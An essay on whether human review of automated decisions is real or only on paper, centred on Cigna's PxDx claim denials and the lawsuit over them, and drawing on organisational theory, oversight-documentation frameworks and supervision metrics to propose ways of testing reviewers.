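Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether the procedure on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a company doctor to approve the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that they would "click and submit", and that 50 denials took ten seconds.

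Each denial had a doctor's approval, so a list of approvals would have looked complete. The timing showed that the doctors had not studied the patients' files, since nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. Timing is mainly useful for showing that a review did not happen. If a doctor had kept each claim open for ten minutes, she might have been reading it or doing something else.

Cigna's own estimates suggest why the reviews were so short. In 2014, before adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. This would save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. If so, a proper review would have cost more than the denial saved, and adding the test made financial sense only if the doctors did very little.

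Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them. It described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that patients had already received the care. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a further statement that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". That may fairly describe a list of codes, but a doctor who approves its results can defer to it just as she might to a neural network.

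Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It said a doctor could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It also argued that doctors can work efficiently because its policies rest on peer-reviewed evidence.

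The speed of the reviews may matter less than what the doctors looked at. A doctor who checks the procedure and diagnosis code against the policy mostly repeats the comparison the software has just made. She can catch a malfunction, but however long she takes, she can't identify a patient for whom the policy is wrong unless the claim contains a sign of it. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

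Cigna could reply that doctors exercised their judgement when they wrote the policy, and that nobody needs to repeat it 300,000 times. That is a reasonable way to make some decisions. But the policy then determines the outcome and the signature adds almost nothing, so the company should test the policy instead of counting signatures.

The lawsuit depends partly on this point. Six patients sued in 2023, claiming among other things that their plans promised a decision by a doctor. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, according to Courthouse News, the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also dismissed three of the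 six patients from the case because Cigna supplied evidence that PxDx wasn't involved in their denials.

But he allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Cigna had interpreted its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he found that this interpretation conflicted with the plans' plain language. At that stage a judge assumes that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

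A fourth patient left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let the case proceed on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides proposed a timetable in which arguments over that request run until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). An earlier order set the trial for November 2027, more than four years after the first complaint.

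### Why empty reviews survive

Cigna's savings may explain why its reviews were short, but not why it had doctors approve the denials at all. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures, such as this approval step, because regulators, funders and the public regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. When a structure would get in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets people work as before, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. Decoupling lasts because everyone avoids inspecting the work too closely and assumes that the others are acting in good faith.

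At the triage desk, each party could honestly point to someone else's part in the arrangement. The manager believes that the nurses review the labels because the procedure requires it. The nurse assumes that the hospital would have given her more than 20 seconds if the review mattered. The software company has a contract under which a clinician makes the final decision.

Power (1997), in *The Audit Society*, explains why inspection may not expose the gap between documented and actual oversight. Auditors can rarely examine the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. An inspector asks a hospital for its oversight policy, training certificates and approval log, finds all three, and reports that the hospital has human oversight. Power called such audits "rituals of verification", which reassure people more reliably than they inform them. He also described an opposite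 danger, that people change their work to suit what auditors can count, as staff might in a hospital with a target for overrides.

These theories describe tendencies, and neither was about AI. They are also hard to prove wrong from outside, because a decoupled review and a real one look alike until someone tests them. Money is a simpler explanation for much of what happened at Cigna, but one detail is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's theory. A former executive who helped to conceive PxDx told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey area, so they sent it to the legal department, which approved it. That review addressed whether the procedure was lawful, which is separate from whether a doctor using it would ever notice a bad denial.

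In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Because the policies are written as if they can, he argued, the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms acceptable to officials who might otherwise have rejected them. On this view, an empty review does harm even if it never changes a decision for the worse, because the hospital might not have bought the software without it.

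Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For a triage desk, the evidence might come from a trial in which nurses sort patients with and without the software, and the hospital measures how many of the software's errors they catch.

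Testing each arrangement before deployment, as Green proposes, seems better than assuming that oversight works until somebody is hurt. His first flaw could be called too sweeping, since people do catch errors in some settings, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors did, but that variation is a reason to test each arrangement. A more serious problem for his plan is that nurses who know they are in a trial, in the software's first month, may be far more alert than the same nurses a year later. Evidence from before deployment can justify starting to use a system, but someone has to keep collecting it afterwards.

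### In defence of records

Organisations should not cut spending on records to do more testing, because people can't contest what happened to them if they can't find out what it was. The sub-postmasters whom Horizon ruined had a right to dispute its figures but no access to the fault records that would have helped them.

The Cigna story depends on records. The company sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and reporters worked from a spreadsheet of those numbers. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages to the plaintiffs. The scorecards would have looked different if doctors had been reading the files, so they were useful evidence that the reviews were empty, although nobody had compiled them for that purpose.

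That suggests recording the circumstances of a decision as well as the decision itself. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, the opening post asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode a system, what she saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and whether she could still intervene. One reply points out that some of these facts exist only at that moment, so nobody can reconstruct them later. The discussion is a handful of opinions from practitioners, some of whom promote their own frameworks. Suppose the telephone service saves what was on the nurse's screen. If the man collapses, anyone reviewing the case could see that the screen didn't mention his near-faint, which they couldn't learn from the entry "approved, 14:07".

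Manheim and Homewood want organisations to write more, but to write an argument. Simply stating that there is a human in the loop proves nothing, they say. A developer or deployer has to make a case that its supervision is sufficient for the risks, and without an explanation that outsiders can examine, its claims are indistinguishable from "safety-washing". They provide a form with seven entries:

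- the method;
- when it applies and what type it is;
- which risks it addresses;
- what the person does;
- what has to be true for it to work;
- how it can fail;
- how and when someone will review it.

The fifth and sixth are the most useful for the telephone service. Under "what has to be true", an honest manager would write "the summary contains the warning signs that the caller mentioned", and would then have reason to check whether it did, perhaps before the man rang. A less careful manager could write "staff have received training" and move on to the next box.

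Gaube and colleagues offer an initial template for documenting how an organisation arranges oversight, and they apply it to several fields. Its underlying framework separates a task from its oversight. In their example, software looks for bleeding in brain scans and radiologists use its results, while a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance. The description of the oversight includes how the two groups of radiologists communicate and how much time the hospital allocates to reviewing outputs, so an allocation as short as 20 seconds per label would at least be visible.

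They also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals, and it would help if organisations stated which one they claim to meet. In *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, they find and correct wrong outputs. In *synergy*, they rely on the system when it is right and step in when it is wrong, well enough that the combination does better than either alone. Seeded errors test error detection, but not whether the nurses could sort patients on a night when the software was down, or whether the department does better with both than with either alone.

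To measure supervision, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates, coverage, detection and remediation. They don't define these in detail, but a natural interpretation is the share of errors that reach a reviewer, the share of those that she catches, and the share of those that someone then puts right in time. Suppose one telephone service has a nurse approve every case, and another has her study a selection that contains 30% of the errors (invented figures):

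| | Coverage | Detection | Remediation | Errors put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse approves every case | 100% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Nurse studies a selection | 30% | 80% | 90% | 22% |

An approval log measures only something like coverage, so the first service looks far better in the log even though it corrects fewer than half as many errors. Measuring the detection rate requires seeding errors or rechecking a sample of cases. To measure remediation, someone has to follow the correction through to the patient or to the document that goes to the court. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so a service would also want separate figures for errors that can kill.

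Manheim and Homewood also describe five levels of maturity. At the lowest, teams don't define their risks, and any controls they have count as safety-washing. At the highest, they address every appropriate risk, publish how they do so before deploying the system, even internally, and keep monitoring for new risks. The levels are a reasonable guide for an auditor, but none specifies how many errors reviewers should catch. An organisation could reach at least the middle of the scale by publishing an accurate account of its risks and methods, even if its nurses miss nine errors in ten.

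### Signs that someone is governing

Someone who visits a hospital or a telephone service can look for four things, all of which its staff could also fake.

**Someone tests the reviewers.** A good test includes both correct outputs and errors that resemble the system's real ones, and it breaks down the results by type of error. The best sign is a change made after a bad result, such as a screen that now shows the caller's own words. Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, would ask whether reviewers can catch realistic failures in their normal working conditions rather than in a quiet training room.

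Testing reviewers with seeded errors becomes a formality when the errors are easy and everyone knows when to expect them. The hospital then reports a 98% pass rate each quarter and never changes anything. A test that nobody has ever failed is weak evidence of good reviewing, as is an unbroken run of approvals, because both can happen when reviewers aren't checking carefully.

The hospital reviews the cases in which nurses overrode the software's label, finds out what happened to the patients, and works out who was right and why. If the nurses were usually right about patients who looked ill, the hospital can add a field to the form to record whether a patient looks ill. It also needs to review a sample of cases where the nurse and the software agreed, because the disagreements don't include errors that both made.

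When oversight is only documented, a nurse who disagrees with the system has to choose a reason from a drop-down menu. She picks "clinical judgement" every time because it is the first option, and a manager receives a monthly chart of the answers. If only overrides require an explanation, she may also learn to agree. Measuring disagreement in order to reduce it is worse, and HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes a case at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. According to the newsletter, which is critical of insurers, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

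**Someone can suspend the system, and has done so.** A named person on each shift, including overnight, can switch the software off without asking a committee, and the nurses can still triage patients while it is off. A past suspension is much better evidence of this than a written power to suspend, because nobody knows whether an unused power works in practice. Very good software may never have given anyone a reason to stop it, in which case an unannounced drill is a fair substitute.

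The power to override the AI becomes a formality if the hospital runs its drill once a year, at a quiet hour, with extra staff on duty. The same happens if the person who holds the power knows she would have to explain the longer queue to her managers the next morning, and that they would disapprove.

**People affected by a decision can bring their own evidence.** ProPublica reports that PxDx rejected a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then went to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found, seven months after the test, that it was justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had done more than click to deny the claim but still reached an absurd result, so the reviewer's independence seems to have mattered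 at least as much as the extra attention.

An appeal process can be fair to everyone who uses it and still leave most errors uncorrected. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have gone unchallenged. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed algorithm-based denials, but that about 90% of the denials they appealed were reversed. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives less extreme figures for private Medicare plans overall in 2023, when patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of the time.

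People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so those success rates don't show that 80% or 90% of all denials were wrong. But they do give an insurer a reason to find out how many were. It could send an outside reviewer a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, together with the patients' records. If it relies on appeals alone, it will learn of its errors only where patients had the time and money to appeal.

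At the telephone service, hardly anyone will appeal against "low risk", since most callers are glad to hear it. The service would have to ring a sample of them the next day and ask what had happened, using questions the software didn't write. Those calls could become paperwork too if they turn into a satisfaction survey. The callers with indigestion would rate the service highly, and the man who nearly fainted might not answer because he is in hospital.
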